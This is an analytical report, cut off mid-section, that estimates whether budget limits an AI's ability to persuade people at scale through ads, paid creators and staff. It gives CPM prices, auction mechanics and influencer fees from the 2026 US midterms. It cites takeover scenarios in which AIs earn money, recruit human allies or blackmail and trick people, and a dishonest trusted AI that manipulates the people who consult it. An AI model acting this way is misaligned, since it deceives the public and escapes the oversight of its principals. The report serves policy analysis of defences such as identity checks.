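# Does Money Limit How Many People an AI Could Persuade Through Advertising, Paid Creators and Hired Staff?

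## The question and how to set up the estimate

Mass persuasion means trying to change what large numbers of people think or do by putting messages in front of them. Companies, parties and governments mostly do this by buying advertising, paying people with a following to mention a product or cause, and employing staff to write, post and answer replies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages at almost no cost. AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them browse websites, send email and make purchases over many steps with little supervision. An agent could in principle run a persuasion campaign from start to finish, but it would still have to get its messages seen, which usually costs money.

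Writers on AI risk have argued for years that an AI could get money and spend it on people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) supposes that AIs no smarter than humans have, for whatever reason, begun to coordinate against humanity. On his assumptions, the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, and each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a quantitative trader. The copies could make money, rent more hardware and recruit human allies to hold property for them. In a footnote, he adds that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send the payment itself, from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Karnofsky is writing about outright defeat and expressly sets aside subtle manipulation, but his argument extends easily to persuasion, because an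 AI that can pay for a server can also pay for an advertisement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, argues that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker can do, and can get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *The Problem*, MIRI's general statement of its position, says an AI would have reason to do this because power, influence and resources help with most goals it might have.

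Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize this style of reasoning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint is partly justified here, since neither Karnofsky nor the MIRI page estimates what it costs to persuade anyone. The real cases of AIs with money are so far odd and small. Stein, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, describes an experimental AI that became a millionaire by accident when cryptocurrency traders created a token based on its posts. The Decoder reported on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents supposedly offer people money for errands, such as $100 for holding a sign in public. In *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs*, Gizmodo doubted that agents acting on their own had created the tasks, and described one sign-holding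 job as a contest that paid only the top three entrants.

Whether money is the limit affects how to defend against an AI persuasion campaign. Banks and payment firms already have to identify their customers. If money limits how many people an AI can persuade, those checks look like the main obstacle to such a campaign, and tightening them looks like the obvious policy. If something else is the limit, tighter checks could cost a good deal and barely change how many people it persuades.

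### Binding constraints and the doubling test

A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it a little would raise the result, while loosening any other limit would change nothing. Suppose a campaign has $50,000 to spend on advertising at $10 per 1,000 showings, enough for 5 million showings, but the platform lets a new advertiser buy only 2 million in the first month. The campaign would spend $20,000 and have $30,000 left over. Doubling the budget would add no showings, while doubling the platform's cap would raise the total to 4 million. If the platform raised the cap to 8 million, the campaign would stop at 5 million because the money would run out first.

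Real campaigns seldom have such a sharp cutoff, so a rougher but more useful test is whether doubling the budget would nearly double the number of people persuaded. Money is the limit if the number rises from 10,000 to nearly 20,000, but not if it rises only to 11,000. A result around 15,000 means that money is one limit among several, and it should be reported that way.

Whether money limits how many people an AI could persuade depends on its starting budget. Money limits almost any campaign that has $1,000, but it may not limit one that has $10 billion. An analyst therefore wants to estimate the level of spending beyond which doubling the budget no longer persuades more people.

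Money can be the limit even when persuasion is expensive. Suppose each persuaded person costs $5,000 because hardly anyone changes their mind, and the next person would cost the same. Doubling the budget would then double the number of people persuaded, so money is still the limit. Resistance becomes the limit only when the persuadable people start to run out and further spending goes toward people who won't change their minds.

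### From money to changed minds

Money buys impressions. An impression is one showing of a message to one person. Some people who are shown a message give it their attention, some of those change their view, and some of those later act differently, for example by voting another way or no longer buying a product. Most of the money goes to impressions that don't change what anyone does.

The political scientist John Zaller described the middle of it in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first has to receive a message, which means that it reaches them and they take it in. Then they have to accept it. The chance that the message changes their opinion is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of the second:

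P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that they received it)

When one of the two chances is high, the other tends to be low. People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also recognise and reject the ones that clash with what they already believe. People who ignore politics would accept more of the messages they received, but they receive few. In many of Zaller's cases, people who paid a moderate amount of attention changed their opinions the most. Spending on advertising mainly raises the chance that people receive a message. It can put the message in front of an inattentive person ten times, but it does much less to make a committed opponent agree.

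Some round, invented numbers show how the losses add up.

| Step | Invented rate | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | – | $10,000 |
| Impressions | $10 per 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attention (receiving) | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |
| Changed view (accepting) | 1 in 500 | 100 |
| Changed behaviour | 1 in 10 | 10 |

Advertisers call the price of 1,000 impressions the CPM, for "cost per mille". The effect per impression is the average chance that a single showing changes a view. Here it is 1/20 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. Since 1,000 impressions cost one CPM and change 1,000 times that many views, the cost of each change is:

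cost per persuaded person = CPM / (1,000 × effect per impression)

With the invented numbers this comes to $10 / (1,000 × 0.0001), or $100. A changed behaviour costs ten times as much, $1,000.

The formula uses the effect per impression, which differs from the effect per person when people see a message more than once. The campaign in the table, with its million impressions, might have a reach of 100,000 (the number of different people who see the message) and a frequency of 10 (the number of times each person sees it). It would then have persuaded one in a thousand of the people it reached. An experiment that measured the effect on each person after all ten showings would report that same rate, and putting it straight into the formula would make persuasion look as if it costs a tenth of what it does.

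The formula also gives the average cost per person persuaded, while the doubling test depends on the cost of persuading the next one. Suppose a second $10,000 buys another million impressions, shown to the same 100,000 people, and changes only 20 more views. The average cost rises from $100 to about $167, which may still look reasonable, but each of those 20 people cost $500. Doubling the budget raised the number of people persuaded only from 100 to 120, so money had stopped being the limit even though the average showed little change.

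Paying someone to comply is different from persuading them. A person paid $100 to hold up a sign may not believe what it says. The estimate counts their pay as a cost, like any other hired worker's, and counts them as persuaded only if their own view changes.

### Channels, payments and the people behind them

Legitimate channels are ways to reach an audience that are open to anyone who pays or posts. They include advertising, hired staff, an account of one's own, and paid creators (people who publish to a following on social media, also called influencers).

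Two other purchases can look the same to someone scrolling past. One is an aged account, a social media account whose history makes it look established. Selling one usually breaks the platform's rules. The other is a paid post that the creator doesn't disclose to the audience, which in the United States goes against the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements. Both have a market price, so both belong in a threat assessment, but that price understates the true cost because the buyer can lose the whole purchase as soon as the platform notices.

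This report uses a few terms from finance to discuss how an AI would pay for advertising, creators and staff. A payment rail is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer or a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value level with a currency). Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require financial firms to identify their customers and monitor their transactions. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Advertiser verification is a platform's own check on who is buying its advertising, and is separate from KYC.

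For example, when a small marketing firm tells its AI agent to buy advertising with the company card, the firm is the principal, its majority shareholder is the beneficial owner, and the card network is the rail. The bank did its KYC when the firm opened the account. The rules require the bank to know only people and companies, so they don't cover the agent that chooses and buys the advertisement.

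### Five answers to the question

Some would say that money does limit how many people an AI could persuade. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that as AI lets capital replace human labour, money buys more real-world results than it used to. Applied to persuasion, this would mean that an AI gets its writing and planning nearly free and mainly has to pay to reach an audience. But the same essay also notes that the rocket company Blue Origin lost out to SpaceX despite having more funding, so a rich competitor today can lack something that money doesn't readily buy.

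Others would say that attention is the limit. People can look at screens for only so many hours a day, and a bigger budget may just raise the price of those hours or show the same people the same message again. Each ad impression also leaves little room to persuade. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares a superintelligence to a brilliant chess program that loses to a mediocre human because it can use only half its pieces. On this view, an AI limited to 500 words would struggle to talk an ordinary person into something monstrous. Most advertisements are far shorter than that, although most advertisers also want much less from people.

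A third answer is that people are hard to persuade. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults already hold ideas that resist replacement, but points to adults whom existing chatbots have swayed, some of them to their own ruin. Better evidence against stubbornness as a general rule comes from four experiments summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems beat expert human persuaders in text, both on policy issues and on how much money people gave to charity. The humans could match the AI when the researchers artificially constrained it. This is strong evidence that AI can get people to accept a message, but we can learn little from it about getting them to receive one, because the experimenters supplied the audience, and people in a conversation are already giving the attention that an advertiser has to pay for.

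The main limit might be identity rather than money. An AI has no passport, and money is of little use to it if no bank, platform or employment agency will let it open an account. Doubling its budget would then achieve nothing until another person or company agreed to hold another account for it. This limit is reassuring only to the extent that such people are hard to find. The AIs Karnofsky describes recruit them, and an agent working for a willing human principal has one from the start.

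The last answer is that nothing limits how many people an AI could persuade, because AIs get an audience for free. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give some of the best examples. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, large numbers of users demanded it back, and in another case a language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Neither model bought advertising. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds the example of a fake whistleblower's account of a food delivery company, generated by AI and posted on Reddit, which went viral and fooled a great many readers. But the essay's main concern is that people already consult AI systems and trust them, so a dishonest one would not need to go looking for an audience. A politician would ask it for advice and then for the evidence on the other side, and it would pick out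 the weakest.

"Nothing binds" can't be literally true, since the number of people is finite. The serious version of the claim is that a campaign can reach a very large number of people for free before it meets any limit. The examples don't establish that much, because viral posts are rare successes among a huge number of posts, and the ones that few people see rarely get written about. The trusted adviser scenario also assumes AIs that outperform humans at every remote task, with no safeguards in place, which the essay openly presents as a pessimistic case.

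Free reach complicates the doubling test. If a campaign persuades 10,000 people at no cost and another 1,000 through advertising, doubling the advertising budget raises the total from 11,000 to at most 12,000. The test correctly shows that money isn't the limit, but a campaign limited by how much attention it could get would produce much the same ratio. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst also has to estimate how many people the campaign would persuade with no budget.

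### The order of the estimate

The estimate follows the money along the chain, and only then asks where the money would come from and who could stop it.

1. Price the channels: advertising first, then paid creators, then accounts and staff.
2. Work out how much reach a platform's feed gives away, and whether good content or a large budget earns it.
3. Convert reach into changed minds, using experiments that measured the change.
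4. Check whether the effect holds up as budgets grow, since the doubling test turns on this.
5. Estimate how much money an AI could earn or receive from others.
6. Find where identity checks on payments would stop that money, and where they would let it through.
7. Do the same for checks outside the payment system, advertiser verification among them.
8. Run the whole chain with low, middle and high figures, then double the budget and see how many more people change their minds.

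## What advertising reach costs

The average price of 1,000 ad impressions (CPM) in the United States ranges from under $10 to just over $40, depending on the medium. Individual advertisers pay far less or far more than the average, so an estimate based on a single CPM can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### Prices by medium

The table below lists prices from 2025 and 2026, and one from the 2024 US campaign. The television prices marked "in advance" are for 30-second primetime ads in the 2026–27 season, which networks sell in a yearly round of deals called the upfront. These prices are estimates by the research firm Media Dynamics, reported in Advanced Television's *Streaming takes majority of primetime upfront ad dollars* (2026). Advertisers can also buy streaming ads as they go, through software. Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* gives results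 for the third quarter of 2026 from the Association of National Advertisers, a trade body that tracks those purchases.

The evidence on ad prices in social feeds is weaker. Synter's *Meta Ads CPM Benchmark* (2026) covers only 80 accounts connected to one company's software, and Stackmatix's *Facebook Ads Cost Per Impression* is a marketing firm's guide. The YouTube prices come from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a Yale study that compared the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaign advertising.

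| Medium | Price per 1,000 impressions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television, in advance | $41.65 | Advanced Television |
| Streaming television, in advance | $25.90 | Advanced Television |
| Cable television, in advance | $17.70 | Advanced Television |
| Streaming television, through software | $20.37 | Digiday |
| Facebook, US average for 2025 | $22.20 | Stackmatix |
| Meta's platforms, median account, early 2026 | $13.51 | Synter |
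| YouTube non-skippable ads, Google's figures | $2.70 to $8.10 | Chen and colleagues |
| YouTube non-skippable ads, 2024 US campaign | about $50 | Chen and colleagues |

The last two rows describe the same product, a video ad that people have to watch before the video they chose. Chen and colleagues took the low range from Google's data and the high figure, which was six to eighteen times as high, from political practitioners. They note that ads cost more close to a major election. Campaigns also target narrow groups of voters in contested states, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. An AI trying to shift opinion across a whole country over a year might pay close to Google's range, but one trying to reach undecided voters in Pennsylvania in late October should expect to pay the practitioners' price.

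Prices on social feeds vary even more. In Synter's sample, a tenth of accounts paid $2.70 or less and another tenth paid $69.73 or more.

Television ad prices vary by type of television. A streaming impression costs about 3.4 times as much as one on traditional television, judging by figures from the measurement firm iSpot reported in *Streaming takes 48.7% of US TV ad spend on 21.9% of impressions* (Rijo, 2026). Yet in the table, a primetime broadcast ad costs more than a streaming one. Both can be true because traditional television also includes cable and daytime programmes, where ads are cheaper.

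These prices also go out of date quickly. Meta (2026) reported that its average price per ad rose 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though it showed 10% more ads.

### How an auction sets the price

Facebook, YouTube and most other online platforms sell advertising by auction. They hold one each time a person scrolls to a free slot or starts a video, and it takes a fraction of a second. The exact formulas are private and differ between platforms, but the ranking depends roughly on the bid, the predicted response and the quality of the ad. With invented numbers, it works like this:

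1. A woman in Ohio scrolls to a free slot. The platform gathers the ads whose buyers asked for people like her. Suppose there are two, from advertisers A and B.
2. A has bid $2 for a click, and B has bid $3.
3. The platform predicts how likely she is to click. It gives A's ad a 1% chance and B's a 0.5% chance. Multiplying bid by chance, A's ad is worth 2 cents to the platform and B's is worth 1.5 cents.
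4. The platform adjusts for quality. People often hide A's ad, so it deducts 0.3 cents, which leaves A with a score of 1.7 cents.
5. A still has the higher score and wins. It pays just enough to tie with B, which is 1.8 cents, because the platform takes off the 0.3 cents before comparing the two.

A therefore pays $18 per 1,000 impressions. Without the quality deduction, it would pay $15. Some auctions instead charge the winner its full bid, and advertisers in those auctions learn to bid lower.

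Platforms put much of their engineering effort into step 3. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss* describes Lattice, a model Meta uses to predict how ads will perform. An AI that writes more appealing ads would pay less to show them, but the platform rewards only responses it can observe, such as clicks and purchases. It can't observe whether someone has changed their mind about immigration. A persuasion campaign that bids for clicks may therefore pay to reach people who click often, many of whom already agree with it.

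In this example, A's price depends heavily on B's bid. To show the same woman the same ad, A would have paid $8 per 1,000 if B had bid only $1, and $19 if B had bid $3.20.

### Why prices rise near elections

Suppose a third campaign, C, arrives in the last week before an election and values the slot at 4 cents. A loses it and would have to more than double its bid to get it back. Candidates will pay such prices because money left over after election day can't win them votes. EMARKETER's *$11B midterm ad race may drive record CPMs in key battlegrounds* describes political campaigns as highly price-inelastic, meaning higher prices barely reduce how much they buy. EMARKETER expected them to outbid commercial advertisers in 2026, mainly in the contested states.

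Political advertisers concentrate their spending in the last weeks before an election. Kurz's *Political Ads Spiked a Week Before Midterm Elections, Nielsen Says* reports that political ad spending in the final week before the November 2026 midterms was 2.9 times its level over the preceding six weeks. In 2024, October alone accounted for 46% of political spending on streaming television, according to an analysis by the advertising firm MiQ in Digiday's *With so much at stake, midterm election spending is insane*. Netflix and Amazon Prime Video don't take political ads, so Basis' *How Political Advertising Will Impact the Media Landscape in 2026* predicted the sharpest price rises on services that do, such as Hulu, Roku and YouTube.

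Local television stations mostly sell airtime at set rates instead of by auction, and they charge different buyers very different prices. WKAR's *Lansing-Jackson TV market has booked $39 million in political ads* (2026) examined two Michigan stations' filings from the Democratic Senate primary. One candidate's campaign had placed 572 ads for $92,165, or about $161 each. Outside groups supporting a rival had run nearly 3,000 ads for more than $6 million, or over $2,000 each. Better time slots may explain part of the gap, but US law also entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Outside groups have no such right, and neither would an AI or a company acting for one.

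A campaign without an election deadline can avoid the weeks when advertising is most expensive. Stackmatix puts the average US price of Facebook advertising at $28.09 in November 2025, when retailers advertise for the holidays, and at $17.12 in January 2026. An AI that waited those two months would have got about 60% more impressions for the same money.

### Ten showings for every adult

The United States has about 260 million adults. Suppose an AI wants each of them to see an ad ten times. Ten is a common target. Josh Hovey, a public relations consultant, told WKAR that political advertisers want people to hear a message eight to ten times before it sinks in, although that is a rule of thumb and not a measurement. The sum is short:

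260 million adults × 10 showings = 2.6 billion impressions

At a CPM of $10 this costs $26 million, or 10 cents per adult. At $50 it costs $130 million, or 50 cents per adult.

Enough advertising space exists for this. The 102 companies in the Association of National Advertisers' benchmark bought 23.1 billion impressions through software, nearly nine times as many as this would take. But an average of ten showings per adult would be spread unevenly, because platforms can only show ads to people who use them. Someone who spends four hours a day on a video app creates far more ad slots than someone who opens it twice a week. The hypothetical split below also averages ten showings per adult.

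| Group | Adults | Showings each | Cost at a $10 CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 52 million | 34 | $17.7 million |
| Moderate users | 104 million | 7 | $7.3 million |
| Light users | 52 million | 2 | $1.0 million |
| People who see no ads there | 52 million | 0 | $0 |

The campaign has spent its $26 million, but only a fifth of adults have seen the ad at least ten times. Two-thirds of the money went on showing it to those people 34 times.

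If the AI buys more of the same advertising, showing the ad ten times to each moderate user raises the total cost to about $37 million, an extra 11 cents per moderate user. Reaching ten showings for each light user takes $130 million, five times the original budget, and the increase from $37 million works out to $1.79 per light user. By then the heavy users have seen the ad 170 times, and the remaining group still hasn't seen it. At a $50 CPM, the same campaign would cost $650 million.

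A careful buyer would do better than this, because platforms let advertisers cap how often one person sees an ad. A perfect cap of ten would stop the waste on heavy users. Light users would still be expensive, because they create few ad slots and all the advertisers who want to reach them bid for those same slots. If their impressions cost $50 per 1,000 and everyone else's cost $10, reaching the first three groups ten times each would cost about $42 million. Light users would make up a quarter of the people reached but more than 60% of the bill. Caps also work best within a single platform, and most people use several. Jaime Vasil of Basis told TheWrap that political advertisers need to see more clearly whether they are reaching new people across broadcast, streaming and digital media or the same people again.

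Multiplying an average CPM by a whole population is a mistake, because the average comes from impressions that advertisers chose to buy, and those went mostly to people who were easy to reach.

A related mistake is to confuse the cost of reaching 1,000 people with the cost of 1,000 impressions (CPM). Chen and colleagues spent $96.35 on a small Meta campaign that 8,253 users saw, or about $11.70 per 1,000 people. If each user saw the ad twice, the CPM was half that. Using $11.70 as the CPM would then double the estimated cost of showing each person an ad ten times.

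### Ads that nobody watched

Advertisers also pay for impressions that no one sees, such as an ad at the bottom of a page that the reader never scrolls to. In the Association of National Advertisers' benchmark, only 43.1% of the money spent through software went to impressions that could be measured and seen, had no detected fraud, and appeared on sites that didn't exist mainly to carry advertising. Another 28.5% went to fees for the companies that run the buying and selling.

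The largest part of the remaining spending, 19.1% of the total, went to impressions that nobody could measure, though many people may have watched those ads. On streaming television, counting only the impressions that passed raises the average CPM from $20.37 to $32.26. Ten showings for every American adult would then cost $84 million instead of $53 million.

Cheap impressions fail these tests more often. The better-performing half of advertisers in the benchmark paid an average CPM of $9.12, while the other half paid $6.75. Adjusting for quality narrowed the gap from $2.37 to $1.06. Even an impression that passes may get very little attention, because under the usual industry standard a video ad counts as viewable when half of it is on screen for two seconds.

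A cost estimate should account for unseen ads exactly once. If an experiment measured the effect of ads as platforms normally deliver them, its result already includes people who didn't look, so the analyst can use the ordinary CPM (the price per thousand impressions). If the experimenters made people watch, the analyst needs to use either a higher price or a smaller effect.

### The 2026 midterms for comparison

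AdImpact, an ad-tracking company, counted $12.06 billion in political ad spending in the 2025–26 US election cycle. According to Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for ’28*, this was the most on record and the first time that spending on a midterm had exceeded spending on a presidential election. *ΜΜΕ ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report from To Pontiki, gives the full split by medium.

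| Medium | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | $5.85 billion | 49% |
| Streaming television | $2.66 billion | 22% |
| Digital, including social media | $1.91 billion | 16% |
| Cable television | $1.28 billion | 11% |
| Radio | $282 million | 2% |
| Satellite television | $83 million | 1% |

The midterm total is more than 90 times the $130 million in the example, and about $46 for every American adult. Even at a CPM of $50, that would buy more than 900 impressions per adult. The midterms involved many campaigns advertising repeatedly, so the total is far more than one campaign would need to reach everybody once.

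Thousands of candidates and groups shared the $12.06 billion. Senate races took $3.39 billion, races for governor $2.61 billion and House races $2.44 billion, and most of the rest went to state legislatures, local offices and ballot measures. Much of the spending paid for opposing messages to the same voters. Digiday reports $5.51 billion in spending for Republicans and $5.11 billion for Democrats.

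Spending was heaviest in a few close races. California and Texas were the only states above $1 billion, but together they received about a fifth of the total, roughly their share of the population. Spending was much more concentrated within states. WKAR's *Mid-Michigan's 7th District race sets a U.S. House record for ad spending* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $66.3 million on ads in that one race. A congressional district has roughly 600,000 adults, so they spent about $110 per adult, over 200 times the 50 cents in the expensive version of the example. Some of that money paid for television ads shown to people who lived outside the district and couldn't vote in it. In the Lansing market, which has about 266,000 households with a television, political advertisers had booked $39 million on four stations with more than five weeks to go, or about $147 per household.

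A single large advertiser is a better comparison for a national campaign. Rick Jackson spent about $203 million on advertising in his run for governor of Georgia, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That is more than it would cost to buy ten impressions for every adult in the country at $50 per thousand impressions. The section "Whether larger budgets persuade more people" discusses whether spending on this scale changed votes.

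### When the audience runs out

In some places, campaigns bought much of the available advertising time. Kurz reports that in the last week before the election, political ads made up 40% of all broadcast ads in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and 75% of those during the late news. A new buyer could advertise during the late news only by displacing another advertiser, and would pay a very high price to reach people who had just seen several other political ads.

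However much they spend, advertisers can't use a streaming service to reach viewers who pay for its ad-free version. Advanced Television reports that streaming services carry only 25% of the primetime advertising on offer, because many viewers choose ad-free versions and the other versions show fewer ads per hour than traditional television.

Online platforms forecast how many people an advertiser can reach. When Chen and colleagues looked up a month-long campaign of non-skippable ads, YouTube estimated 42 million unique viewers, which they cite as a sign of how much advertising YouTube has to sell. That is a very large audience for one campaign, but only about 16% of American adults. Showing the ad to all 42 million viewers ten times would take 420 million impressions, which would cost $4.2 million at a $10 CPM and $21 million at $50.

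An AI with $100 million to spend that month would therefore run out of new YouTube viewers long before it ran out of money, if the forecast is about right. The forecast of 42 million depends on the budget and audience that the buyer enters, so it isn't a hard limit. The AI could also advertise for more months, use other kinds of ad or move to other platforms, if they accept it as an advertiser (see "Checks outside the payment system"). But each extra month, ad type or platform would add fewer people than its own forecast suggests, because many of its viewers would already have seen the ad, so five months at 42 million viewers each would reach fewer than 210 million people.

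## What paid creators cost

Paid creators deliver a message in their own voice, inside the content their followers came to watch, whereas an advertisement appears next to it. Disclosed fees range from $10 to $400,000. Few can be converted into a price per 1,000 views, the closest equivalent to a CPM, but most of those that can are within the range advertisers pay on social media.

### Fees from $10 to $400,000

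The best price data come from California, where campaigns have to report what their subcontractors pay. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor there in 2026, hired creators at every level, and Semafor reported that his campaign's offers ranged from $10 for a post to nearly half a million dollars for communications consulting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, also reports payments by other campaigns, including that of Katie Porter, who ran against Steyer.

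Two prices in the table come from other sources. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group paid up to $30 a post for videos about affordability. *Dark Money Group Offers Influencers $1500 To Post Against Progressive* (Crooks and Liars, 2026) describes a $1,500 offer to a creator called Amanda Informed for a post attacking a congressional candidate in Illinois.

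| Creator | Fee | Followers | Fee per 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, Steyer's lowest offer | $10 a post | few | – |
| Ordinary people, progressive group | up to $30 a post | few | – |
| Amanda Informed (offer) | $1,500 | 100,000 | $15.00 |
| Josh Greene, for Steyer | $21,500 for three videos | 800,000 | $8.96 per video |
| Avery Cyrus, for Porter | $25,000, apparently for one post | 9.5 million | $2.63 |
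| The Shade Room, for Steyer | $25,000 | 28 million | $0.89 |
| Foos Gone Wild, for Steyer | $50,000 | 3 million | $16.67 |
| Carlos Eduardo Espina, for Steyer | $400,000 | 14 million | $28.57 |

Espina's fee looks the most expensive partly because it also covered advising the campaign. The other fees aren't proportional to audience size either. Foos Gone Wild, a meme account from Southern California, cost almost 19 times as much per follower as The Shade Room, a celebrity gossip account with followers all over the country. Steyer needed to reach Californians, which probably explains some of the difference.

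The same creator can also charge very different prices. Greene, a left-wing commentator, received $300 from a congressional candidate in New York and posted at least five videos promoting him. He received $750 from a group supporting a candidate in Pennsylvania, $3,500 from a group supporting a senator in Massachusetts, and $21,500 from Steyer. Greene says he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. If other creators do the same, an AI could hire them cheaply to promote a popular cause but might not be able to hire them at all for something they dislike.

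Prices in 2024 were similar. One creator told CBS that someone with her following could get $3,000 to $10,000 or more for a video, according to The Blaze.

### The price of 1,000 views

Followers are a poor guide to views. Most followers miss any given post, and a feed may show it to many people who don't follow the account. The comparison with advertising therefore needs the number of views:

price per 1,000 views = 1,000 × fee / views

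Campaign filings don't include views, but likes allow a rough estimate. Semafor counted over 17,000 likes on The Shade Room's post for Steyer. If we assume that between 1% and 5% of viewers liked it, between 340,000 and 1.7 million people saw it, and Steyer paid between $15 and $74 per 1,000 views.

At $13.51 per 1,000 impressions, the median price on Meta's platforms in Synter's sample, $25,000 would buy about 1.85 million ad impressions. The Shade Room could match that by reaching 7% of its followers. The $50,000 for Foos Gone Wild would buy 3.7 million impressions, more than the account has followers, so that post would have had to spread well beyond them to be as cheap per impression as an ad.

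Some payers avoid the problem by paying per view. Townhall's *Influencers Got Payouts to Post Pro-Talarico Content* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that a group called Frontier Media paid dozens of TikTok accounts $4 per 1,000 views for videos favourable to James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Talarico's campaign denied involvement. Townhall is a conservative outlet hostile to Talarico, but the figure is useful because it applies to every video in the programme, popular or not.

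Creators have good reason to accept $4 per 1,000 views, because it is at least four times TikTok's standard payment. TikTok pays about 10 cents to $1 per 1,000 views, according to TheWrap's *Creatorverse*, and YouTube pays less than 20 cents on average for its short videos. For the sponsor, $4 is still less than a third of Synter's median ad price.

Many of the views bought at $4 per 1,000 last only a second or two, because TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play. The buyer also has little control over who is watching. About one in eleven Americans lives in Texas, so if the audience were spread evenly across the country, 1,000 views by Texans would cost $44. The actual price could be lower, because TikTok may well show videos about Texas mostly to people who live there. An AI trying to persuade the whole country wouldn't have this targeting problem.

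Some sellers advertise even lower prices. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* quotes a man who claims to run more than 500 "ghost creators" and to charge up to 95% less per view than ordinary social media advertising. Taking 95% off Synter's median would leave a price of about 68 cents. His claim is a sales pitch, and he also said he had lost 95% of his channels in one month.

An AI could also make the videos itself. Hundreds of accounts with AI-generated presenters posted pro-Trump content before the 2026 midterms, and some posts got more than 500,000 views, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. The founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to produce. TikTok called the accounts spam and said it planned to remove them.

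### The video with 3 million views

One of the creators Bensinger and Thompson identified, Alex Forrester from Utah, posed on TikTok as Drew, a young man struggling to get by near Dallas. His video comparing the cost of living in Texas and California got nearly 3 million views. If he received the top rate of $30, the group paid about one cent per 1,000 views, less than a thousandth of Synter's median ad price.

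That figure is nearly useless for planning a campaign, because it covers only one successful video out of the many the group paid for. The companies that organise such programmes expect most posts to fail. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, their theory is that paying for hundreds of nearly identical posts is more likely to produce a viral one than spending the same amount on a single post by a famous creator.

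Suppose a campaign buys 1,000 posts at $30 each, and they perform as follows. The numbers are invented, but a few posts usually get most of the views on social media.

| Posts | Views each | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 90 | 5,000 | 450,000 |
| 900 | 300 | 270,000 |

The campaign has spent $30,000 on 4.62 million views, or $6.49 per 1,000. The typical post cost $100 per 1,000 views. Without the one very successful video, the average would have been $18.50 per 1,000, so whether the programme was cheaper than advertising depends on that video.

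A campaign that bought 100 posts would have about a 10% chance of getting that video. One that bought 10,000 could expect about ten such videos and a fairly predictable average, provided the feed kept showing similar posts (see "Whether feeds reward good content or a large budget"). Paying $4 per 1,000 views passes this risk to the creators, who earn almost nothing from a video that few people watch.

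### Who stands between the payer and the creator

A buyer doesn't have to find and manage creators one by one. *Paid to Post*, a report by the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, maps the firms that do this work. According to the summary in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026), new organisations recruit political creators and deploy them for parties, businesses and super PACs (groups that can raise unlimited money for elections). Marketing firms, talent agencies and online marketplaces also connect buyers with creators.

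Steyer's campaign hired a strategy firm called Group Project, which set up a marketplace on SideShift, a site where creators sign up to make posts for clients. Creators received a brief listing the issues to mention and the audiences Steyer wanted to reach. One Missouri woman earned $1,320 for dozens of videos supporting Steyer, or at most $55 each. She later appeared in videos from other accounts as a Michigan resident worried about the cost of living there. A news story on the California State Senate's *In The News* page describes another creator, with nearly 11,000 followers, whose linked accounts posted 34 times in ten days to support Steyer or criticise his main Democratic rival.

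Money for better-known creators passed through more intermediaries. Group Project hired Gutsy Media, which paid Greene through UnderCurrent, the agency that represents him. The public can trace these payments because California requires campaigns to report payments by subcontractors. Campaigns for federal office don't have to report them.

Each firm between a campaign and a creator also takes a share. If three firms each kept 15% of what they received, the campaign would have to spend about $1,630 for the creator to get $1,000. An estimate based only on creators' fees would then be more than a third too low.

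A campaign of ordinary size is unlikely to run short of creators. American brands expected to spend $43.9 billion on creators in 2026, according to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing*, more than three and a half times the spending on all political advertising in the midterm cycle. A $10 million campaign would be about 0.02% of that market. But most of those creators sell products, and many would turn down political work. Buyers often don't need the cash immediately, since brands usually pay 30 days after a campaign and some take three or four months. An unknown client might not get those terms.

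### Whether creators check who pays them

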